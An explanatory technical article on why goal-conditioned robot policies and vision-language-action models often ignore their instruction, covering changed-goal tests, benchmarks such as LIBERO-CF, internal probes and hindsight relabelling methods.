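# Techniques that strengthen a policy's causal dependence on its goal input

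## What it means for a policy to depend on its goal

In robotics and machine learning, a policy is the function that maps what a machine observes to the action it takes next. A goal-conditioned policy generates that action from both the current state and a goal, which describes what the action is for (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*). It is usually written $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $g$. The goal may be a target position, an image of the finished scene or a sentence such as "put the bowl in the sink". The state includes all the policy's other inputs, which for a robot arm are camera images, joint angles and sometimes a record of recent motion.

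Engineers train such policies mostly by reinforcement learning or by imitation. In reinforcement learning the policy acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and training shifts the policy towards actions with higher scores. Imitation learning starts from demonstrations, which people usually record by steering the robot remotely. Its plainest form is behaviour cloning, which treats the recordings as a supervised-learning problem. *Flow-Based Single-Step Completion for Efficient and Expressive Policy Learning* (2025) gives the loss for a policy without a goal; with $g$ added it becomes

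$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,g,a)}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s, g)\right].$$

The loss falls as the policy puts more probability on the demonstrator's action, regardless of how the policy computes that probability.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a goal-conditioned policy whose goal is an instruction in ordinary language. Developers fine-tune a vision-language model, a network pretrained on web images and text, to output robot actions. According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), the class began with RT-2, and most recent models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters. A VLA for manipulation typically outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot executes before it queries the model again.

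Several different actions are often right in the same state, and a policy that predicts their average may carry out none of them. Diffusion policies avoid this by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until an action remains, so repeated runs can produce different valid actions. Roboticists adapted the method from image generation by generating actions instead of images, with the observation as an input (*Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers*, 2026). Kadam and Parsa list flow matching, a closely related method, as the current default in frontier systems. It trains a network $v_\theta$ to predict the velocity that carries a noise sample $z$ to a demonstrated action $a$, with the loss $\|v_\theta(a_\tau, s, g, \tau) - (a - z)\|^2$, where $a_\tau = (1-\tau)z + \tau a$ is a point on the line between the two. Both kinds of policy take the goal as one input among several,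 as behaviour cloning does.

### From a slow planner to a fast policy

A planner that searches at run time must use its goal to choose actions. He, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *PlayPolicy*, built one for a robot hand that turns a cube. A policy that takes no goal input proposes 1,024 candidate action sequences, a learned model of the hand and cube predicts 50 steps ahead for each, and the planner picks the candidate whose predicted outcome best matches the target orientation. It executes 25 steps and searches again. The target is used only to score the candidates, but those scores determine which candidate the planner picks, so a new target takes effect at the next search.

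Searching like this takes time, so He and colleagues add an optional step. They run the planner inside the learned model, from recorded starting points towards sampled goals, and store each action sequence it picks. They then train a policy on these sequences by behaviour cloning, with the recent history and the goal as inputs. The policy outputs actions directly, without a search.

The planner chose actions by how well they served the goal, but the distilled policy receives the goal as one input among many and may learn to almost ignore it. If the builder ran the planner towards only one goal from each starting point, the network could reproduce every stored choice from the starting point alone. It would look like a faster copy of the planner until someone changed the goal partway through a task, and then it would keep pursuing the old one. This is most dangerous when the new instruction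 is to stop. *DeRail* (2026) describes a robot policy that often kept moving after the instruction changed to "remain still".

In a familiar scene with the familiar goal, a policy that infers the task from what it sees does just as well as one that uses the instruction, so ordinary performance doesn't reveal whether a policy depends on its goal. Inferring the task this way is the scene shortcut, which *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a vision shortcut. The paper explains that a scene allows many tasks but the demonstrations cover only a few of them, so the policy comes to associate the scene with those few. The arm's own position and motion can also reveal which task is under way.

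### Changing the goal and nothing else

The action matches the goal in recorded data, and also when a goal-blind policy runs on its usual tasks, because the scene predicts both. Observation alone therefore cannot show whether a policy depends on its goal, so an experimenter has to intervene. In causal inference, $do(X = x^*)$ means setting one input to a chosen value while every other input keeps the value it had. *A Causality-aware Infer-diagnose-refine Framework for Test-time Modality Adaptation in VLA Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this operation to a VLA's camera images and joint readings, with the instruction fixed. Testing dependence on the goal requires changing the instruction instead. A policy depends on its goal to the degree that $do(g = g')$, with $s$ fixed, changes the action in the way that $g'$ requires.

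*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) gives a simple physical example. An apple lies on the left and a banana on the right, and the instruction is to pick up the apple. One of the tests changes the instruction to the banana but keeps the scene the same. A policy that depends on its goal will now reach right.

The phrase "in the way that $g'$ requires" matters, because a policy can react to a new goal with a wobble, or with a move towards the wrong thing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes*, turn the requirement into a number. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the policy's average action when the instruction changes at a fixed state, and let $d^\star$ be the change that the new task calls for, which they estimate from successful executions of that task.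 Their transmission ratio is

$$\rho = \frac{\langle \Delta, d^\star \rangle}{\|d^\star\|^2}.$$

It equals 1 when the policy makes the full required change and 0 when it makes none of it. A change perpendicular to the required one also counts as 0.

Conditional mutual information does the same job without any notion of a correct action. It is the amount by which knowing the goal reduces uncertainty about the action, once the state is known:

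$$I(A;G \mid S) = H(A \mid S) - H(A \mid S, G).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. With natural logarithms it is measured in nats, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.693 nats. *ReSteer* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses this quantity as a stand-in for steerability, which it defines as a policy's ability to act on a new instruction from any state. The paper reports that the quantity correlates strongly with the success rate after a switch. Unlike $\rho$, it can be computed without specifying the right action, but it does not distinguish right responses from wrong ones.

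### Two cups

In a simple example, a gripper is at position 0 on a line, with one cup at −1 and another at +1. The goal is "left" or "right", the action is a move to −1 or to +1, and the demonstrator always moves to the cup the goal specifies. A fraction $q$ of the demonstrations from this state have the goal "right".

A policy that follows the goal predicts every action with certainty, so its behaviour-cloning loss is zero. A goal-blind policy has to give the same probabilities whichever goal it receives. The best it can do is to move right with probability $q$, and its average loss is then

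$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q).$$

Any fixed probability other than $q$ gives a higher loss. At $q = 0.5$ the goal-blind policy loses 0.693 nats per decision, the maximum. At $q = 0.05$ it loses 0.199, so having the right-hand cup as the goal in one demonstration in twenty is enough for more than a quarter of the maximum penalty. At $q = 0$ it loses nothing. The right-hand cup is still visible in every recording, but the instruction is always "left", so the loss is the same whether the network uses or ignores the instruction.

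*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best policy without the instruction has a higher loss than the best policy with it, by exactly $I(A;G \mid S)$ computed on the training data. This gap can never exceed $H(G \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the goal that remains once the state is known. In the cup example, the gap equals $H(G \mid S)$ because the action fully reveals the goal. If the two goals were "pick up the left cup" and "pick up the left cup and pour", the first movement would be the same for both, and a goal-blind policy would have no extra loss at that point, however evenly the demonstrations were split between the goals.

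Li and colleagues prove the counterpart of $q = 0$. At any state that occurs with only one instruction in the demonstrations, replacing the policy's response with one that ignores the instruction does not change the imitation loss. The result holds for the flow-matching loss as well as log-likelihood. It depends on which combinations of state and instruction occur in the data, so more demonstrations of the same kind make no difference.

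Contrast between goals matters at each state separately, and a dataset can have plenty of it at one state and none a moment later. Suppose the demonstrations split evenly between the two cups at position 0. At position +0.5, the gripper is halfway to the right-hand cup, and every demonstration that passes through has the goal "right", so the penalty for ignoring the goal drops from 0.693 to zero. A policy trained on these data may well choose the correct cup at the start and still ignore a change of goal at +0.5.

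*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same dependence on contrast in a real benchmark. The team trained a VLA with the instruction masked and tested it on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of LIBERO's four suites, each scene goes with a single task, and the masked model succeeded in 90.2, 99.6 and 86.0 per cent of trials, against 97.8, 98.8 and 92.0 per cent for the ordinary model. In the fourth suite, several tasks share one scene, and the masked model succeeded in 9.8 per cent of trials, against 97.4 per cent for the ordinary model. High scores on the first three suites are thus poor evidence that a policy uses its instruction. On recordings from real robots, the team measured an action loss of 0.13 without the instruction and 0.08 with it. They call the two losses comparable, which seems generous because the first is about 60 per cent higher. The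 instruction does carry information in those recordings, though much less than a reader might expect from such varied data.

A goal-blind policy's behavior depends on the type of policy. Under a squared-error loss, the best goal-blind prediction in the cup example is the average action, $2q - 1$. When the demonstrations are evenly split, this average is 0, so the gripper stays between the cups and picks up neither. A diffusion or flow policy instead goes to one cup or the other at random, so it satisfies the instruction half the time. In a handful of trials, it can be mistaken for a policy that follows its goal but sometimes fails to carry it out.

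The cups example also shows how the two measures of dependence differ. Switching the goal from "left" to "right" requires the action to change by +2. A policy that follows the goal makes that change, so $\rho = 1$. A policy that always picks the wrong cup changes its action by −2, so $\rho = -1$. But if the two goals are equally frequent, the mutual information is 0.693 nats for both policies, because the goal fully determines the action in each case. This matters less for Chen and colleagues, who consider only policies that already complete each task reliably under a fixed instruction.

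Mutual information also depends on the distribution of goals it is averaged over. At $q = 0$ the training distribution contains only one goal, so $I(A;G \mid S)$ on that distribution is zero even for a policy that would go to either cup on request. The value on the training data therefore measures how strongly imitation penalises a policy for ignoring the goal. Measuring what the policy has learned requires supplying both goals at the same state.

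### Where a builder can intervene

The data come first because they determine $q$. A builder can record or construct examples in which the same state appears with a different goal, and can label old recordings with the outcomes they reached. The architecture determines how the goal enters the network and how easily the other inputs can outweigh it. A builder can also add a loss term that penalises the policy when the goal cannot be inferred from its actions. Input masking hides the goal, or the other inputs, in a random share of training examples. Finally, at sampling time, a builder can amplify the goal's effect on the trained policy's actions.

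Of these, only changing the data alters $H(q)$. If the data contains no demonstration of "right" from this state, a term that rewards mutual information would reward any action that differs from the left-hand one, including a move to empty space, unless the network has learned what "right" means from other scenes. Exaggerating the goal's effect at run time has a similar limit, because there is no difference to exaggerate if the policy gives the same output for both goals.

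## Testing whether the policy follows a changed goal

To measure what any of these changes achieved, a builder needs to run the same test before and after it. The robot starts from the same state in runs with the familiar goal and runs with a different one, and the builder records which object it goes for.

The new goal must be achievable, because otherwise a failure does not show that the policy ignored it. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) used simulator checks to help choose 59 changed tasks in LIBERO scenes. Each check confirmed that the robot could grasp the object and reach the destination, and that the simulator could detect success. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally requires that the scene offer at least two achievable goals, exactly one of which matches the instruction.

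### Recording where the robot goes

In one experiment, Fang and colleagues tested π0.5, a flow-matching VLA from Physical Intelligence, on a real robot with three identical white cups. They fine-tuned the model on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup and one demonstration for each of the others, then gave each instruction ten times. The table shows how often the robot went for each cup.

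| Instruction | Middle cup | Left cup | Right cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the cup in the middle" | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| "Pick up the cup on the left" | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| "Pick up the cup on the right" | 7 | 0 | 3 |

A policy that follows its goal puts its counts on the diagonal, whereas a goal-blind policy produces much the same row for every instruction. This policy is close to goal-blind. When told to go for the left cup, it did so in two trials out of ten and went to the middle cup in the other eight, which points to the scene shortcut. If the team had recorded only the two successes, the low score could have come from poor vision or a failure to understand "left".

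The builder should also count trips to any other object separately. Guru, Argus and colleagues (*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, 2026) tested policies in cluttered simulated rooms without training them there, and the policies acted on the wrong object about 30 per cent of the time. The policies had not learned a task in those rooms that they could repeat, so a wrong pick alone is weak evidence of a scene shortcut.

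Reaching the right object and finishing the task also need separate scores. Zhao and colleagues tested GR00T N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA, on picking out a named object among five distractors. It reached the requested object in 76 per cent of trials but lifted it in 17 per cent. Its main trouble is the grasp, though its success rate alone would suggest that it ignores its instruction.

In all these tests, a policy can sometimes succeed by chance. Hou and Zhao point out that a policy that ignores language can average a success rate of at most $1/k$ over $k$ tasks in the same scene, provided that no run completes two tasks at once. A test with five or six candidate objects is therefore much more informative than one with two.

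Results for novel goals should be reported separately, because a policy may switch between trained objects and still fail on new ones. Zhao and colleagues held out whole object categories from fine-tuning, and π0.5 reached the requested object in 81 per cent of trials with those categories, against 82 per cent with familiar ones. The held-out categories were new relative to the fine-tuning data, but the underlying vision-language model was probably trained on web images of most household objects.

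A fix can reduce performance on the original tasks, so the builder should rerun them from the same starting states and report the change next to any gain. At a true success rate of 50 per cent, ten trials give a standard error of 16 percentage points and fifty give 7, so ten trials per instruction can reveal a collapse like the one with the cups but not a modest loss.

### LIBERO-CF

Fang and colleagues turned this kind of test into a benchmark, LIBERO-CF. It keeps the LIBERO layouts and gives the robot counterfactual instructions, meaning feasible tasks that fine-tuning covered rarely or never in that scene. There are 50 tasks in four suites, and the team ran each task 50 times:

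- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only background in training.
- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the trained one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) uses objects that never appeared in fine-tuning.

The grounding rate is the share of trials in which the gripper touches the target object, whether or not the policy completes the task. The success rate is the share in which the policy completes the task. Each has a "faithful" version, scored against the instruction, and a "biased" version, scored against the scene's training task. The two grounding rates can add to more than 100 per cent because the gripper may touch both objects in one trial. On CF-Spatial, π0.5's predecessor π0 touched the requested object in 70.9 per cent of trials and the object from the training task in 37.1 per cent.

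The next table gives the results without any remedy, as percentages averaged over the four suites. OpenVLA-OFT is a 7-billion-parameter VLA that predicts actions by regression, and X-VLA has 0.9 billion parameters.

| Model | Touched requested object | Touched old object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
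| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

Averaged across suites, all four models completed the unrequested task more often than they touched the requested object. Results varied widely between suites. π0.5 touched the requested object in 51.6 per cent of trials on CF-Long, 11.4 per cent on CF-Object and 20.7 per cent on CF-OOD, which uses unseen objects. Its success rate on CF-OOD was 6.9 per cent.

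The models may have failed because they could not do the new tasks. To check, the team removed the old target from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the instructions. π0.5's grounding rate rose from 39.3 to 68.5 per cent and its success rate from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent, so it had the skill to complete many of the trials it had failed. The test is slightly generous, because removing an object also leaves the robot fewer wrong choices. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in only 14.4 per cent of trials, so distraction by the old target explains only part of its failure.

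The team also ran the standard LIBERO tasks without instructions. OpenVLA-OFT still averaged 69.1 per cent, against 97.1 with the instruction, and π0.5 averaged 51.7 against 96.9. On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98.2 per cent without the instruction and 98.4 with it. On the Goal suite, where ten tasks share one scene, it scored 10.0 per cent without the instruction, which is the $1/k$ ceiling for a policy that can't tell the $k$ tasks apart.

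A changed goal can also differ from the trained one in order or length. In another real-robot test, the trained task was to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When Fang and colleagues asked for only the apple, π0.5 often added the banana too. Those runs would have counted as successes if the test had stopped once the apple was on the tray.

### Encoded but not obeyed

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to the new goal inside the network. They changed only the name of the object in instructions such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". Each scene came from LIBERO's Object suite and contained six objects, all of which also appeared in training. They counted a trial towards an object if the robot made a committed approach to it or tried to handle it.

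π0.5 moved towards the new target in 13.0 per cent of trials and towards the old one in 86.5 per cent. Choosing among the six objects at random would have done slightly better on the new target, at about 17 per cent. GR00T N1.7 went for the old target in 96.5 per cent of trials. So did two world-action models, which also learn to predict future camera images, in 98.3 and 96.3 per cent. On real robots π0.5 went for the new target in 10.8 per cent of trials and the old one in 80.8.

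This result is not inherent to the architecture. After Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes where the instruction was necessary, it reached an alternative target in 72 per cent of trials and the original target in 74 per cent. The two experiments differ in robot, objects and scoring, so the gap between 13 and 72 per cent only roughly indicates how much the training data contributed.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the new target's name had been lost on its way through the network. They used a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a network's internal states. For each of 60 combinations of scene and instruction, they averaged the hidden vectors at the instruction's words and trained the probe to identify the requested object. It was almost always right on held-out examples, in both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. This is not very surprising, because the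 object's name is in the input and the probe reads the positions where it appears. But the result does rule out the explanation that fine-tuning erased the name.

A goal can be perfectly decodable and have no influence on the action. Suppose a network's internal state is the pair $(s, g)$ and its action is $a = w_s s + w_g g$. If training leaves $w_g = 0$, a probe can still read $g$ from the second entry without error, yet changing $g$ never moves the arm. More generally, let $H$ be the internal state from which the network computes its action. The action can carry no more information about the goal than $H$ does, so

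$$I(A;G \mid S) \le I(H;G \mid S).$$

Builders can use a probe to assess the right-hand side and a changed-goal test to assess the left. A pretrained language model makes the right-hand side large before robot training begins, even if training on the demonstrations then does nothing to increase the left-hand side.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much each kind of input contributes to the action through attention, which a transformer uses to draw on its other tokens. For π0.5 the instruction's share was 26 to 28 per cent on LIBERO, 9.7 per cent on the real robot and about 1.7 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. In one example the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, but the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the gripper still went to it. After fine-tuning, the representation of the instruction varied more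 with the scene and less with the target than before. The team says that none of these observations establishes a cause.

Attention shares can also mislead. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked chosen connections inside π0.5. When they stopped the action tokens from attending to the instruction, success on the Goal suite was 96.5 per cent, against 96.0 normally. That suite can't be solved without the instruction, so the image tokens probably already carry the goal, because image and text tokens exchange information before π0.5 generates any action. When Shi and colleagues blocked that exchange as well, success on the Goal suite fell to 10.5 per cent. Success on the Spatial, Object and Long suites fell to 70.5, 46.0 and 71.5 per cent, not far from the 68.2, 56.6 and 71.6 that Fang and colleagues measured with no instruction.

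So the goal can have substantial influence even when the instruction tokens have a small share, and an accurate probe does not show that it does. Internal measurements can help a builder find where the goal gets lost, but the changed-goal test is needed to determine whether the goal controls the action.

### Robustness to wording is a different property

Many evaluations of language in robot policies reword the instruction without changing the goal and check that success holds up. A policy that ignores its instruction passes this test. Testing whether a policy depends on its goal requires changing the goal and checking that the action changes too.

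In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that rewriting the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by 15.6 points, while changing the robot's starting pose lowered it by 59.9. The smaller drop may reflect the policy ignoring instructions rather than understanding paraphrases. A blank instruction left its score on the Object suite largely unchanged, and when the team named a different object and scored the robot on that, success fell almost to zero. The robot tended to carry on with the old object. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) replaced an instruction with a meaningless string of letters, and the robot followed nearly the same path to the same bottle.

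Some tests even give a policy a higher score for ignoring the changed instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a test that replaces every instruction with a generic command such as "do something" and counts success on the original task. π0 with the paper's own method averages 62.5 per cent, with 96.2 on the Object suite and 5.4 on the Goal suite. The command doesn't identify the task, so any success has to come from the scene.

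A fall in success under a corrupted instruction does not prove that a policy depends on its goal. Without an instruction, success on the standard tasks drops to 18.5 per cent for π0 and 51.7 per cent for π0.5, which suggests that π0 relies on language more. On LIBERO-CF, however, the two touched the requested object about equally often. An empty instruction is an unusual input, so it can disrupt a policy whether or not the goal steers it. Jiang and colleagues found that a random sentence cut π0.5's success on the Object suite from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent, but when given a valid request for another object, the policy mostly went to the old one.

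The π0.5 model that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned showed the reverse pattern. It followed changed targets well, but it reached for an object in all 100 trials with a blank instruction and in 99 of 100 trials where the instruction named an absent object. Builders will also want to know before deployment whether a policy acts without a valid goal, but this is a separate question from whether a valid new goal redirects the arm.

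Sensitivity to wording can also spoil a changed-goal test. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that π0.5 turned on a simulated stove every time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". If the new goal is worded unfamiliarly, a failure may be due more to the wording than to the goal. For π0, searching for the best phrasing of each task shrank the gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks from 21 points to 3. The safest way to change the goal is therefore to reuse a training sentence and swap one noun for another that the policy knows. If the goal is novel and the policy knows no noun for it, the builder should try several phrasings before concluding that the policy can't follow it.

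Watts and Cui also gave π0.5 convoluted instructions. These cut success from 97 to 47 per cent on tasks from the fine-tuning set but made no measurable difference on other tasks, where success was already about 50 per cent. They suggest that the policy attends to language only where training has taught it to. If so, the steady score on the other tasks does not show better understanding.

Wording tests rank models differently. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), success on paraphrased instructions ranged from 51 to 82 per cent across models. The model with the best average on LIBERO-Plus, which mixes visual and language changes, came fourth on the paraphrases. A builder who reports wording robustness should name the rewordings used and put the score in a separate column from the changed-goal results.

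## Relabelling recorded trajectories with the goals they reached

The easiest way to change the training data is to keep the recordings and change their goals. Hindsight relabelling trains on a recorded trajectory as if the outcome it reached had been its goal. If a robot tried to push a box to one spot and left it at another, the run becomes a successful example for the second spot. Leslie Kaelbling proposed the idea in 1993, and *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) made it a standard tool of reinforcement learning.

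They wanted to train on a reward that almost never arrives. The robot receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, so an untrained policy collects nothing but −1 and has nothing to learn from. Hindsight experience replay works as follows:

1. The robot pursues a goal $g$ and records each transition $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$.
2. The algorithm stores the transition with that goal and its reward, as $(s_t, g, a_t, r_t, s_{t+1})$.
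3. It picks another goal $g'$ that the episode did achieve, such as its final state, and recomputes the reward as $r'_t = r(s_t, a_t, g')$.
4. It stores the transition again, as $(s_t, g', a_t, r'_t, s_{t+1})$.

Both copies train a Q-function $Q(s, a, g)$, which estimates the total future reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ under goal $g$. For the relabelled copy the loss is

$$\left(Q(s_t, a_t, g') - \left[r'_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a, g')\right]\right)^2,$$

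where $\gamma$, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The policy learns to choose actions with a high Q-value for the goal it receives.

The relabelled copy is valid because the goal affects the reward but not the dynamics (Florensa, Degrave and colleagues, 2019, *Self-supervised Learning of Image Embedding for Continuous Control*). The original goal influenced which action the robot chose, but once it had acted, physics would have produced the same next state under any goal. This assumption fails if, for example, a person in the room hears the instruction and hands the robot the cup, because the next state then depends on the goal and the relabelled tuple is false. The training algorithm must also be off-policy, meaning that it can learn from actions that another policy chose.

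Andrychowicz and colleagues tested relabelling on a puzzle in which each action flips one of $n$ bits and the goal is a random pattern. The algorithm solved puzzles of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. A simulated arm trained with relabelling learned to push, slide and lift objects almost perfectly, but it learned none of these tasks without it. The best replacement goals were states from later in the same episode, with four or eight goals for each transition. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, also use later states from the same episode, as positive examples for a contrastive critic. *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025) adapts the 2017 method to goals with logical structure.

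### Imitating the relabelled data

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, dropped the Q-function. Their method, goal-conditioned supervised learning, treats every trajectory as an expert demonstration of how to reach the states it passed through. From one trajectory of $T$ steps it builds the dataset

$$\mathcal{D}_\tau = \{(s_t, a_t, g = s_{t+h}, h) : h > 0,\ t + h \le T\}$$

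and minimises the behaviour-cloning loss $-\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, s_{t+h}, h)$, where $h$ is the number of steps left. A 50-step run yields 1,225 examples. The robot then collects new runs with the improved policy, and the cycle repeats.

The method matched or beat both hindsight replay and a standard policy-gradient algorithm on four of five simulated tasks. On the fifth, door opening, it did slightly worse than the policy-gradient algorithm. These results are from 2019, but the method's core, goal-conditioned behaviour cloning, remains standard, and *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on it.

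Ghosh and colleagues prove that minimising this loss on a fixed dataset gives the best goal-reaching policy if the environment is deterministic and the policy that collected the data had some chance of taking every action. Robot demonstrations usually fail the second condition, and that failure matters most for dependence on the goal.

### When new labels create dependence

In the example of the gripper between two cups, if all 100 recorded trajectories go to the left-hand cup, relabelling gives all 100 the goal "left". The fraction $q$ of examples with the goal "right" stays at 0, so a goal-blind policy still has zero loss. Using intermediate states as goals doesn't add any variation in direction either, because they all lie to the left.

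The limit is general. Relabelling changes $g$ but leaves the recorded states and actions alone, so it cannot change $H(A \mid S)$, the uncertainty about the action given the state. For discrete actions such as these,

$$I(A;G \mid S) \le H(A \mid S),$$

and with 100 identical moves the right-hand side is zero. No choice of labels can make the goal informative about an action that never varies. The missing move has to come from a new demonstration, or from a method that synthesises actions for goals the robot never pursued.

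When the recorded actions vary, relabelling can turn the runs of a policy that ignored its goal into data that penalise ignoring it. Suppose a goal-blind policy chose between two cups at random and went to the left cup 50 times and the right cup 50 times, while the commanded goal was "left" in half of each group. Under the original labels, the goal carries no information about the action, so every policy has an average loss of at least 0.693 nats. Under hindsight labels, the goal determines the action, so a policy that follows the goal has zero loss, while a goal-blind policy still has an average loss of at least 0.693 nats.

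A builder should therefore look for states that trajectories with different outcomes cross, partway through tasks as well as at the start.

### Labels in words

Relabelling a trajectory with an instruction is harder than relabelling it with a target position, because someone has to describe what the robot did. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, showed people short clips of a simulated arm and asked what instruction would get it from the first frame to the last. The clips came from "play", in which operators use the arm to handle whatever they like in a room. Annotators labelled less than 1 per cent of the data. For the rest, the goal was each clip's final image. The team trained one policy on both kinds of goal, with separate encoders that map images and sentences into a shared representation.

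Their comparison fits the argument about crossings. With the same amount of data, a policy trained on play succeeded on 47.1 per cent of 18 tasks, against 20.0 per cent for one trained on 100 separate demonstrations of each task. When the instruction changed three times during a run, the play-trained policy completed all four stages in 25.0 per cent of runs, against 7.1 per cent. Training on the full play dataset raised its two scores to 68.6 and 52.1 per cent. Play passes through the same states on the way to many goals, and isolated demonstrations lack this contrast. But play also contains recoveries from mistakes, which help any policy, so the contrast can't explain the whole advantage. All the tests used the same room and objects as the training data.

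A vision-language model can write new instructions for recorded runs during training. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs an instruction several times and reinforces the runs that score above the group's average. If every run fails, all the scores are equal and the policy learns nothing. In the paper's method, the vision-language model writes an instruction for what the robot did in one failed run, then scores the whole group against that instruction.

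They tested it on a real arm with π0.5, fine-tuned on nine tasks with 20 demonstrations each. The new task was to put a green container in a bowl. The initial policy never succeeded and often grasped a roll of tape whatever the instruction was. After 160 training runs it succeeded in 56 per cent of trials, against 22 per cent with GRPO alone. The team trained and scored the robot only on this task, so the 56 per cent doesn't measure whether it can still do the original nine.

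A simulated microwave-closing task gives better evidence that the labels themselves caused the gain. The trained policy succeeded in 94 per cent of trials, but success fell to 0 when the team shuffled the hindsight instructions between groups and left the runs and rewards unchanged. Extra variation in the reward therefore can't explain the gain, which depends on the instructions matching the behaviour.

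On LIBERO scenes with altered tasks, the method matched GRPO's final performance with about a fifth as many runs. The absolute gap can be modest, though. After 20 training steps on the Goal suite, the method had reached 29.1 per cent and GRPO 22.8 per cent. An alternative that imitated the relabelled runs with a contrastive loss reached 1.5 per cent, so cloning relabelled runs is not a safe substitute for reinforcement learning when the runs are mostly poor.

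Relabelling can produce wrong labels. *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a language model to relabel failed runs from text descriptions, and warns that some of the resulting instructions are inaccurate. Xu and colleagues give their model a list of the objects present and let it answer "nothing" or "unsure", and removing any of these reduced the gains. They also report that the method helps little when the runs are repetitive. This is the same problem as with the 100 trajectories, where every label would have been about tape if the arm had grasped the tape every time.

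### Borrowing goals from other trajectories

In offline learning the robot can't collect new runs, so researchers have looked for more goals inside the dataset. Goal swapping relabels a trajectory with a goal that another trajectory reached. Yang, Wang and colleagues proposed it in *Swapped goal-conditioned offline reinforcement learning* (2023) to help policies generalise beyond the recorded pairs of state and goal.

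In the cups example, if a recording that moves left is given the goal "right", a policy that clones it learns to move left when told to go right. This builds the scene shortcut into the data. Swapped goals therefore require a value function to estimate whether the recorded action leads to the new goal. *Prioritized Offline Goal-Swapping Experience Replay* notes that random swaps produce many invalid trajectories, and uses a pre-trained Q-function to replay more often the ones that can reach their new goal.

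In *Actionable Models*, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) tested a version of this relabelling on seven real robot arms, using camera images as goals and more than 800,000 episodes from policies trained on 12 tasks. If the trajectory reached the goal, its final reward is 1. If the goal was drawn at random from the dataset, the final reward is the Q-function's estimate at the last recorded state. When a second trajectory leads from that state to the goal, its high value passes back into the first. The robot placed an object in a container in 66 per cent of trials with this chaining of trajectories and 8 per cent without it.

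Relabelling alone scored 0 per cent on every real-robot skill. Each relabelled trajectory is a success, so a Q-function that gives every action a high value fits the data perfectly. In online training the robot's own failures correct this, but a fixed dataset may have no failed attempts at the goal in question. Chebotar and colleagues sample actions that the data don't contain but the Q-function rates highly, and train their values towards zero. This stops the Q-function from rating every action highly, but it doesn't reveal which untried action would have worked. If the data consist of 100 moves to the left, both left and right end up with a low value for the goal "right". The team also reports that one policy for all goals often does worse on individual tasks than single-task policies, which all exceeded 90 per cent in their simulations.

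Goal augmentation for stitching is a more selective kind of swap, designed for methods without a value function. Suppose one trajectory runs from A through a junction to B, and another from C through the same junction to D. No recording pairs a state near A with the goal D, so a cloned policy never trains on that pair. In *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) show that even unlimited data from the same sources wouldn't include it. They take an example from A whose goal lies near the junction, find a state close to that goal on the other trajectory, and replace the goal with a later state on that trajectory, such as D. The recorded action is still correct because the route from A to D goes through the junction first. Across ten simulated environments, this improved generalisation by up to a factor of 2.5.

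Ghugare and colleagues group states by distance, but Lei, Zhang and Wang (2024) point out in *MGDA* that two states can be close together with a wall between them. They instead use a learned dynamics model to find states that lead to the original goal in one step, and report better results in mazes. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) still uses both plain swapping and Ghugare and colleagues' method as baselines.

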